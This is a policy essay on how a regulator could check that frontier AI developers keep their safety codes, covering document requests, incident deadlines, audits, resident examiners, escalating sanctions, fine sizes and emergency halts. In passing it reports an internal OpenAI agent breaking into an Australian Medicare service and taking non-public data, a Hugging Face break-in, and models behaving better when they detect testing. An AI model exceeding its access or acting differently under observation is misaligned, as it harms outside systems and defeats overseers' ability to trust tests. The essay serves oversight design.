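
An inspector could compare the date of the last test with the date other staff first had access, check that the released model is the one the company tested, and rerun a few tests on the stored copy. A developer whose plan set three weeks of testing would be in breach if it cut that to four days to beat a rival, and nobody would have to decide whether four days was "appropriate".

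The company could still file a weak plan, with easy tests or a stopping point that no model would reach. The third clause therefore needs an accompanying principle that the tests must be demanding enough to show what a skilled and determined user could get the model to do. The regulator would have to apply that principle when the company files the plan, at least a month before testing begins, while the tests are still easy to change and no launch date depends on the regulator's decision.

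## How would the regulator find out whether a code is being followed?

When a developer has filed a test plan and promised to keep dated logs, an inspector has something to check, but nearly all the evidence is inside the company. A regulator can obtain this evidence in seven ways, from reading what the company publishes to stationing regulatory staff in the company's offices. The more intrusive methods generally cost more and need stronger legal powers.

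| Source | Main cost to the regulator | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | A few weeks of reading for each model | None if the code promises the reports; a ban on misleading statements makes them more reliable |
| Document requests | Staff who can read test logs | A power to demand records and penalise false answers |
| Incident reports | A desk that answers at any hour | A duty to report, with a definition and a deadline |
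| Whistleblowers | A small team to check what they say | Protection from retaliation and from confidentiality agreements |
| Third-party audits | Several months of specialists' time for one question | A term in the code; a statute if the regulator is to choose the auditor |
| Direct model testing | Testers and computing power | A right of access to models, including unreleased ones |
| Resident examiners | At least two full-time staff for each company | A right to enter, attend meetings and use internal systems |

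### Reports and documents

Companies sometimes report facts they would rather not admit. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models between February and July. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and discovering it led the company to change its past assessment of chemical and biological risk. A regulator that relied on the company's reports would not have learned of the gap before the company did.

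A report can also reach a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of AI-assisted research in Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. The regulator would therefore need people who can judge an argument, even if it relied only on developers' reports, the cheapest source.

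The regulator can request documents to see records that employees wrote before they expected an inspector. It could ask for the test plan, the logs, the messages in which managers approved a release, and the date most staff got access to the model. If staff got access in May and the dangerous-capability tests ended in June, the developer would have to explain why it didn't wait for the tests to finish.

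A regulator can't use a document request to learn about a conversation that nobody wrote down, and it has to know roughly what to ask for. The regulator also needs a penalty for evasive answers. California's Attorney General, for example, complained that OpenAI had responded to his subpoenas largely with public material. The AI Office can seek fines for evasive answers.

### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

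An incident report is a notice to an authority that a model or its safeguards failed, or nearly failed, in a way that could cause serious harm. Such reports let the regulator learn at little cost about failures it didn't know to ask about, but only if the company has noticed those failures and counts them as incidents.

The breach of an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 shows how long news of an incident can take to arrive. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government agency. It then broke into the Medicare statistics service run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had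 reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, so nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

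There were therefore three delays: 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and nine more inside the Australian government. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have shortened only the second delay. The table applies several possible rules, taking 12 August as the date of discovery.

| Rule | Latest date for telling Australia |
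|---|---|
| No duty (what happened) | 10 September |
| Report within 15 days of discovery | 27 August |
| Report within 72 hours of discovery | 15 August |
| Review agents' activity within a week, then report within 72 hours | 29 June |

The last rule makes by far the largest difference. It would also be the most expensive for developers, because they would have to search enormous numbers of runs promptly, probably using other AI models to do most of the reading. A regulator could limit the cost by requiring the weekly review only for agents that can reach the internet. To address the third delay, the regulator would need a contact point with someone on duty at all hours and a list of the officials that person must call.

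OpenAI said the second delay happened because it wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. It has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, deals with this problem by splitting the report into stages. Companies it covers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A frontier AI code could copy these stages almost unchanged.

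It is less clear which duty would have helped after the Hugging Face break-in in July. A European legislator said officials had learned of it from a company blog, but EU officials have said OpenAI informed the Commission before the public knew. Both accounts could be true if the Commission told few other people. In that case, a stricter deadline for OpenAI would have changed nothing, but requiring the Commission to alert parliament and national authorities, perhaps within a day, would have helped.

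Even if nobody in the Commission knew about the incident, the EU code already required signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Lawyers dispute whether that duty covers incidents during tests, and it would have worked only if it did. California needed a wider definition of a reportable incident. A single clause would fix both problems by requiring developers to report any case in which a model gains access to an outside system without permission, during testing or afterwards, whether or not it does damage.

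The regulator should also ask developers for a regular list of less serious failures. OpenAI disclosed 80-odd losses of control to California. If some of them happened before July, a monthly list might have prompted someone to ask about the test environment before an agent reached Hugging Face.

Companies will under-report near misses if each one could lead to a fine. American aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A regulator could offer AI developers a similar concession for prompt reports of near misses, as long as it didn't also excuse developers that skipped tests they had promised to run.

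### Employees who report a broken promise

An employee may be the only person who can tell the regulator that a manager shortened a test or ignored its result. Receiving this information takes little effort, but the regulator has to check it, because one person sees only part of a large company and may misunderstand a decision made elsewhere. Employees also can't report failures that nobody has noticed, so OpenAI's staff, for example, could not have reported the Medicare breach in July.

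According to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), top Democrats called for new restrictions on AI in November 2026 after Axios reported on safety alarms inside frontier companies. A regulator with a reporting channel that employees trusted would have a chance to investigate such concerns before they became news.

That trust depends on the law, because an employee can lose a job, a career and valuable shares. In 2024 Vox reported that former OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition. A statute could void any such clause where it would stop someone from speaking to the regulator. Without a statute, signatories could promise in the code not to enforce such clauses.

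Some regulators also pay for information. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same formula would give little incentive to report under California's AI law, where 30% of the maximum penalty for a violation is $300,000, probably much less than many senior researchers' shares are worth. Protection from retaliation is likely to matter more than a reward of that size. But in a safety team of six, managers may guess who complained whatever the law provides, so the regulator should make some inspections at random so that a visit doesn't reveal that someone has spoken to it.

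### METR's assessment of Anthropic

One of the most detailed third-party audits is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

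*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing the access Anthropic gave it as "unprecedented". The access covered measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could still decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

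Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a composite score from many benchmarks, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but called this estimate very uncertain.

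Interviews and polls alone would have given a misleading answer. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up from AI was significant but still less than twofold. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly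 be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as roughly two than as below two.

The public sentence was Anthropic's honest best estimate, if only just, but it left out how close the figure was and how unsure the company was about it. An ordinary document check would probably have missed this. METR noticed because it had both versions and knew enough about the subject to see what the difference meant.

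Readers cannot check METR's own conclusions in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

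The arrangement worked because Anthropic chose to cooperate. A developer with something to hide could refuse the review, turn down awkward requests or not invite the evaluator back. METR could still have published its objections, but it had no legal power to make Anthropic comply.

### Who should pay the auditor?

The signatories of the Joint Commitment are due to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient, as the credit-rating agencies had before 2008.

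Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested whether changing how auditors are chosen and paid makes their reports more accurate. Their paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

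The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Pollution is also much easier to measure twice than the strength of a safety argument. But all the changes are feasible for frontier AI. Developers could pay into a fund, and the regulator could choose each auditor from an approved list and have a second team repeat part of the work.

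Randomly assigning auditors would be harder, because few organisations have the necessary skills. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic set the condition that an independent evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. METR meets this condition better than a paid auditor would, but it still relies on developers for access and for free use of their models. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. A legal right of access would remove most of this dependence, because a company could no longer shut out a critical auditor.

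### Testing the model

Auditors who read records depend on the company to have measured the right things. A regulator that tests the model itself can find a dangerous ability that the developer missed, or repeat one of the developer's tests to check whether the published result was accurate.

Outside testers often have little time. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic had given it ten business days of access. METR ran only a few tests itself and based its assessment mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final wording. Such a summary is useful as a second opinion, but a regulator should not let a company edit the regulator's findings.

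Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and may behave better than usual, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence than it appears.

Testers can also attack a developer's safeguards, as METR has done with the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. Such tests are directly relevant to the Medicare case, in which OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice what its agent had done. Whoever carries out the tests, the regulator would need a right of access to monitoring systems and unreleased models as well as products.

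### Examiners inside the company

All the methods so far leave gaps between inspections. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the unsigned American proposal for a hazard scale, would fill them by placing teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models. While a model was still being built, they would check whether its safeguards matched its risk and protected it from theft and misuse. They would deal only with national security and have no say over content or business decisions.

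The proposal compares this with the Pentagon, which stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee work as it happens. The proposal's main models are the federal supervision of big banks and nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. Its regulations require the operator to give inspectors an office and the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid plant staff to announce that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors have traditionally stayed at a site for at most seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

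Teams from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) work on site at the largest American banks throughout the year, and the law allows them to examine all of a bank's affairs. A senior examiner who leaves the agency must wait a year before taking a job at a bank he or she supervised.

Examiners who work on site can still miss problems. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost at least $6 billion. A Senate subcommittee later found that the bank had left important information out of its reports, and that the OCC had not followed up on the warnings it did receive. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the NRC should have identified the corrosion but had relied on inaccurate and incomplete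 information about the plant.

Even so, residents could learn things that other inspectors would miss, such as that a launch date had moved forward, that the testing team had lost half its members or that an experiment had gone wrong the night before. Employees could talk to them without making a formal complaint. Anthropic has shown that the practical arrangements can work. It has given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), although it can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

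The framework leaves out how many examiners each company would have and who would pay for them. It also covers only national security, so an examiner might have no authority to object when a company broke a promise about, say, manipulation. A regulator enforcing a code would have to give its resident examiners broader authority.

Examiners employed by the government could also come under pressure from politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A fixed term for the head of the regulator and a duty to record every instruction from ministers or the White House would help protect the regulator from such pressure, but would not make it immune.

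### What stays secret

Anthropic had a respectable reason for its redactions. A detailed account of how a developer has sped up its research would help its rivals do the same, which might make everyone less safe. Test results can also help criminals if they show how to get round a safeguard. But Anthropic had a conflict of interest, because it decided what the public could see and benefits from favourable conclusions.

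A regulator could take over the decision about what to keep secret. The developer would mark what it wanted to withhold and explain why. The regulator would decide within, say, two weeks, and the developer could appeal before anything was published. The published version would describe each omission in general terms and state whether the conclusion depended on it, as METR did. A few legislators could read the full version in private. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

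Developers will share more if they believe that the regulator can protect their secrets. American officials who leak trade secrets already commit a crime, but a criminal penalty won't stop foreign hackers. The simplest protection is to leave the most sensitive material on the company's own machines. An examiner can inspect training code or model weights there and take away only notes, so the regulator never collects every leading developer's secrets. In this respect, a resident examiner is less of a security risk than a long series of document requests.

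### A year of inspections for five developers

The plan below combines the seven sources to monitor five developers that each release four major models or updates a year. All the figures are illustrative except the 28 weeks for a deep review, which is roughly the effort METR put into its assessment of Anthropic (two and a half people for eleven weeks). One full-time employee works about 44 weeks a year.

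| Work | At each developer | Staff-weeks a year for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Read test plans and company reports | Four weeks for each of four releases | 80 |
| Compare test logs with the filed plan | Two releases chosen at random, six weeks each | 60 |
| Repeat some tests on stored models | Twice, ten weeks each | 100 |
| Deep review of one question, by outside auditors or the regulator's staff | Once, 28 weeks | 140 |
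| Unannounced visit | Once, four weeks | 20 |
| Resident examiners | Two people all year | 440 |
| Incident desk and whistleblower team | Six people shared by all five | 264 |
| Reserve for investigations | Three people shared by all five | 132 |
| Lawyers, security staff and managers | Six people shared by all five | 264 |
| **Total** | | **1,500, or about 34 people** |

A staff of 34 would cost about $10 million a year, or $2 million for each developer, at $300,000 a person including overheads but not computing power. The AI Office's AI safety unit is slightly larger. The salaries may be too low to attract people the developers also want to hire, and the six people on the incident desk would have to be on call to cover nights.

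The inspectors should choose the two releases for the log check after testing has finished, so that the company can't take more care over them. If a developer cut short its tests for one release out of four, the log check would have a 50% chance of catching it. If it did so for two, the chance of catching at least one would rise to 83%, and for three or more it would be 100%. Residents and whistleblowers would improve the odds of catching a single breach, which the random check is most likely to miss.

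Ten of the 34 staff are residents, so a regulator with a smaller budget could begin with 24 people and no residents. It could then place residents only at developers that had suffered a serious incident or that relied heavily on unreleased models for their research. Reviewing every developer once a year ties up staff who might be needed elsewhere. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the regulator should use its reserve of three first and then postpone a deep review at another company. It should keep the random log checks, because a developer that knew inspectors were busy would have a good opportunity to skip a test.

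## What should the regulator be able to do when a code is broken or abandoned?

A developer that cuts a promised three-week test to four days may have misread its own plan or may have cut the test deliberately. A regulator that could only send a letter or shut the company down would have no sensible response to most such cases. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed an enforcement ladder, in which the regulator escalates only when milder steps fail. They draw it as a pyramid because the regulator should use the mild steps at the bottom most often.

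### Why regulators escalate in steps

The ladder is based on tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory. The regulator cooperates at first, gets tough as soon as the company cheats, and cooperates again once the company reforms. If the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, cooperating becomes more profitable than cheating, even for a company that cares only about money.

Tit-for-tat also suits companies with better motives. In nursing homes, coal mines and pharmaceutical companies, Braithwaite met managers who followed costly rules because they thought it was right, sometimes when there was almost no chance they would be punished. A regulator that treats such people as criminals insults them and teaches the industry to resist. But if it never punishes anyone, other companies will take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the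 Second World War and estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible.

The middle steps matter because companies doubt that a regulator will use a drastic sanction if it has no others. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly use it for a minor offence, and the station knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite also expect that the more severe the top sanction is, the more often companies will settle matters at the lowest steps. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group that had enormous powers and almost never used them, but the data could not show whether those regulators achieved more than the others.

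Frontier AI fits part of this theory well, because each developer releases several models a year and would deal with the regulator constantly. But escalating enforcement gradually is harder to defend when a single failure could be catastrophic. Baldwin and Black (2008) point out in *Really responsive regulation* that a regulator may then have to go straight to more severe measures.

Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials who enforced new energy efficiency requirements strictly at first and became more flexible once they knew how willing firms were to comply. A new AI regulator will know little about the developers' habits, so it could reasonably start with frequent log checks and reduce them for companies with a good record.

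### Eight steps for frontier AI

Ayres and Braithwaite's example starts with persuasion and escalates through warning letters, fines and prosecution to the loss of a licence. They expect each industry to need different steps. The table adapts the idea to a developer that cut its testing short. Its time limits are suggestions.

| Step | What the regulator does | Evidence it needs | Procedure and appeal |
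|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explains what the test plan requires | A question or an early concern | Staff keep a note; no appeal |
| Private warning | Sets a date for repeating the test | Records that suggest a breach | The developer can reply, and the reply stays on file |
| Public finding | Publishes the breach and names the developer | Proof that a breach is more likely than not | The developer has three weeks to answer a draft and can appeal to a tribunal |
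| Binding undertaking | Accepts the developer's written promise to rerun the test and pay for an outside check | Facts that both sides accept | Both sign and the regulator publishes the text; a court can enforce it |
| Direction to fix | Orders the developer to strengthen a safeguard by a certain date | A breach, and technical reasons to think the change would reduce the risk | Written reasons; the direction applies during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends it |
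| Fine | Makes the developer pay | Proof of the breach, how long it lasted, what the developer gained and whether it acted deliberately | People who did not investigate the case hold a hearing; the tribunal can change the amount |
| Restriction on release | Limits the model to existing testers, or has the developer switch off some functions | Test results that show a serious risk, or a refusal to run the tests | A hearing first unless the matter is urgent; a fast appeal and a review date |
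| Order to halt | Stops training or use of the model | Strong signs of severe harm that a narrower order would not prevent | The head of the regulator signs; a judge reviews the order within days |

A code could provide for the first four steps by agreement. The other four need a statute, or at least a contract that gives the regulator the same power.

Every step needs a deadline. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss research showing that a company can gain by negotiating instead of complying at once, unless delaying brings a heavier penalty. If a developer spends six weeks discussing a private warning, it may launch the model before the discussion ends.

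The regulator should also publish its reasons for escalating a case, such as concealment, repetition or the severity of the risk. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) suggests that the pyramid appeals to enforcement staff partly because it endorses their professional autonomy. That is a good reason to limit their discretion, especially when rival developers commit the same breach in the same month.

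A developer cannot answer a regulator's case without seeing the evidence, but the file may contain a competitor's secrets or identify a whistleblower. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft EU rules that would let only a company's outside advisers see the file. This is a reasonable compromise, though the advisers would sometimes have to recommend a response without telling their client exactly why.

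### Inspections, threats and candour

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when American companies that promised to police themselves did so. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. Under a federal policy, plants could receive lower penalties if they found, reported and corrected their own violations and committed to preventing more. Short and Toffel used statistical models to test which of these plants later improved their compliance.

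Plants were more likely to keep their promise if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record were also significantly less likely to follow through.

One explanation is that managers who make a promise under threat do so to avoid trouble, and then do only as much as they must. Another is that the threats drew in plants that never intended to change. Because the threats were not assigned at random, the study can't fully separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that inspections work without sanctions, because every plant in it was subject to a binding law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence.

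For frontier AI, this favours frequent inspections and few threats. If a developer has already broken an undertaking, the regulator should be wary of accepting another and should start with a direction or a fine.

A general reminder of the law is probably less damaging than a threat aimed at one company. In September 2026 the European Commission's spokesman said that "in extreme cases" it could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. The Commission was still only asking for information at the time, so it was describing its most severe measures while using one of its mildest, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

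Developers can object that any sanction will end candid cooperation. METR saw unusually sensitive material at Anthropic partly because it could not punish anyone. If a careless message might lead to a $600 million fine, lawyers will check every message and engineers will stop writing down their doubts.

Ayres and Braithwaite found that people confide in a friendly inspector partly because the inspector has power, though they accept that inspectors who behave like police officers learn little. Safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside, describe a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that proved it. A nursing home administrator said of inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." The head of testing at an AI developer could use a regulator in the same way when colleagues want to launch early, but telling the regulator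 would achieve much less if it never punished anyone.

This reply is more convincing for employees than for the company's lawyers, who will be cautious however the inspectors behave. Besides being lenient about promptly reported near misses, the regulator can keep advice and first warnings confidential, though this won't remove the problem entirely. But the EU's experience suggests that goodwill has limits too, since OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their incidents and the AI Office still had to demand more.

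### How large does a fine have to be?

A company that thinks only about money will break a promise if it expects to gain more than it loses. Suppose the breach is worth *G*, the penalty is *F*, and *p* is the probability that the regulator finds the breach and imposes the penalty. The penalty deters the breach only if:

*pF* > *G*, or equivalently *p* > *G*/*F*

A developer with $20 billion in revenue might gain $200 million by skipping a test and launching early. California's law caps the fine for one violation at $1 million. That could not deter the developer, which would keep $199 million even if it were certain to pay. The state would have to prove more than 200 separate violations before skipping the test lost the developer money.

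The EU's maximum fine for a company of this size is 3% of turnover, or $600 million. Facing that fine, the developer would be better off running the test if its chance of having to pay were above one in three.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, one violation would take 800 days to reach $200 million. Daily penalties are more useful against a developer that refuses to hand over its logs, because the company can stop the penalty from growing by cooperating. A skipped test might count as a violation for only an afternoon, so the law would have to specify whether the violation continues for as long as the model is on sale.

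The probability in the formula is the chance of paying the fine, which is lower than the chance of being caught. If random log checks had a 50% chance of catching a shortened test, and 60% of those cases ended in the maximum fine and the rest in no fine, the developer's chance of paying would be 30%, just too low to deter it. Regulators also often fine companies less than the maximum, and appeals delay payment. The table shows how much these details matter for the same $200 million gain.

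| Penalty | Cost to the developer | Chance of paying that would deter it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for one violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| $250,000 a day for a year | $91 million | None is high enough |
| Half of the 3% maximum | $300 million | Above 67% |
| The 3% maximum, two years later | $417 million in today's money, if the developer can earn 20% a year | Above 48% |
| The 3% maximum, at once | $600 million | Above 33% |
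| Four times the gain | $800 million | Above 25% |

Even a fine of 3% of turnover is too small to deter a breach if the gain is large enough. A developer that stood to make $1 billion from an early launch would go ahead even if it were sure to be fined $600 million. A legislature could set the maximum fine at a percentage of turnover or a multiple of the gain, whichever is higher. US federal criminal law already allows fines of up to twice the offender's gain, but a fine that size deters only if the offender is more likely than not to pay it.

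The formula leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which can add to the penalty. But with a $1 million fine and an even chance of paying it, the developer would have to expect to lose another $399 million in business for the test to be worth running. Some executives also care about their company's reputation for its own sake. In earlier research on companies that had been through scandals, Braithwaite and a colleague found that executives cared a lot about bad publicity even when it did little financial damage.

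The formula also leaves out the harm to everyone else. The skipped test might have shown that the model could help someone start an epidemic. A fine wouldn't undo the deaths, and the damage could be more than the company could ever pay for. Fines are therefore not enough for tests that guard against this kind of harm, and the regulator needs the power to delay the release until the developer has done them.

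Finally, the formula treats the company as one person, but shareholders pay the fine, while the manager who cut the test short may receive a bonus for launching on time. British financial regulators deal with this by making named senior managers responsible for particular parts of a bank, and they can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A code could at least require each developer to name the executive who signs off each test plan. Personal penalties would be a stronger deterrent, but they would also discourage that executive from being frank with an inspector, so a regulator should probably reserve them for concealment and deliberate breaches.

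### What stops a developer from leaving?

A heavy fine for breaking a code is of little use if developers can avoid it by leaving. They can comply, breach the code or withdraw from it. The next table compares these choices for the same developer, which would save $200 million a year by not running the promised tests. It assumes that a developer that breaches the code has an even chance of paying a $600 million fine, and that one that leaves loses $20 million from bad publicity. The values for insurance, legal protection and government contracts are also illustrative.

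| Choice | Sum, in $ million a year | Result compared with complying |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and skip the tests | 200 − 300 | −100 |
| Leave, with only bad publicity | 200 − 20 | +180 |
| Leave and pay more for insurance | 200 − 20 − 40 | +140 |
| Leave and lose legal protection | 200 − 20 − 60 | +120 |
| Leave and lose government contracts | 200 − 20 − 150 | +30 |
| Leave and lose all three benefits | 200 − 20 − 250 | −70 |
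| Leave, but a statute requires the same tests and sets the same fine | 200 − 20 − 300 | −120 |

The fine works only if the developer stays in the code, and the developer is better off leaving. Doubling the fine would not help, and it might discourage other companies from joining. Leaving can have few consequences, as when X lost its place in Australia's disinformation code and then ignored the country's media regulator.

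Purchasing rules have the largest effect of the three benefits in this example, because a government can refuse to buy models from developers outside the code. The rule affects only companies that sell to the government, and ministers may hesitate to refuse the best model on the market. Ministers would have to apply the rule at least once before developers believed it would be enforced.

Insurers could charge signatories less, as the nuclear industry's insurer does for well-run plants. This would matter mainly if customers or the law required developers to be insured, because the richest companies can cover their own losses.

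Legal protection would give signatories a defence in some lawsuits if they had followed the code. Ohio has offered a similar defence since 2018 to businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework and then suffer a data breach. But such a defence leaves some victims without compensation, so a legislature should limit it to companies that can prove they followed the code, and exclude cases of gross negligence.

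All three benefits are rewards, and *Rewards and Regulation* (Braithwaite, 2002) argues that rewards are less useful in regulation than punishment because companies tend to game them. A developer might sign the code to win a contract and then neglect its tests. The government should therefore make the benefits depend on the latest inspection, so that a company loses them when it breaks the code as well as when it leaves.

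A statutory backstop is the only measure in the table that by itself makes leaving the code unprofitable, because the law still requires the developer to run the tests after it leaves. The penalty has to be large. If the statute capped it at $1 million, leaving would still be worth more than $179 million to the developer.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second ladder for whole industries, which starts with self-regulation and ends with detailed government rules and automatic punishment. "Enforced self-regulation" comes in between, with companies writing their own rules and a public authority approving and enforcing them. The threat of moving up the ladder gives signatories a reason to press a rival to stay in the code. It could also punish five companies for the departure of a sixth, so it would be fairer to apply a binding duty first to the developer that left. Parliament or Congress should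 pass that duty when the code begins, because it may not be possible later. Australia's government tried to add powers later and could not get enough votes.

The code itself can set some conditions for leaving. A signatory could agree to give six months' notice, keep its commitments for every model it had started training before the notice expired, and cooperate with open investigations after it left. These terms would stop a developer from avoiding an inspection by leaving the week before. A contract or statute would need to make them binding, since a company willing to abandon the code would probably ignore its terms for leaving too.

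### Emergency orders

An ordinary case can take months, but an AI agent that is breaking into other companies' computers may need to be stopped within hours. The American government has no settled procedure for doing so. President Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models but gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that a later framework amounts to licensing in practice. The administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear even which models it covered.

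Lawmakers have since proposed more explicit powers. A bipartisan bill that followed the Hugging Face break-in would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. California and members of Congress made further proposals in November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that none was yet law and criticises them for not defining what would trigger the powers. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it also unclear who would give the order and what would be shut off.

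A trigger that combines a capability with an event would be better than "capable of catastrophic harm", which could describe most of the strongest models even when nothing has gone wrong. The regulator might have to show that a model has gained access to an outside system without permission, that someone has stolen its weights, or that a test has found a dangerous ability with no working safeguard. It would also have to show that waiting for a hearing would probably make the harm worse.

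Even with good triggers, the regulator will stop some safe models. If *q* is the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm that a halt would prevent and *C* the cost of halting a safe model, a halt is worthwhile when:

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*

Suppose a two-week halt costs $100 million and a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage. The halt is worthwhile if the model has more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. A regulator that halted models right at that threshold would stop about 99 safe models for every dangerous one. Each decision would be reasonable on the evidence at the time, but the companies, and perhaps the courts, would see a long series of mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI thought the government had overreacted when it intervened over their models in June 2026.

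The best way to limit the harm from these mistakes is to make emergency orders narrow and brief. Cutting a test agent off from the internet costs a developer far less than withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks use every day. The regulator should have to choose the narrowest order that would contain the danger, and widen it only if the first order fails.

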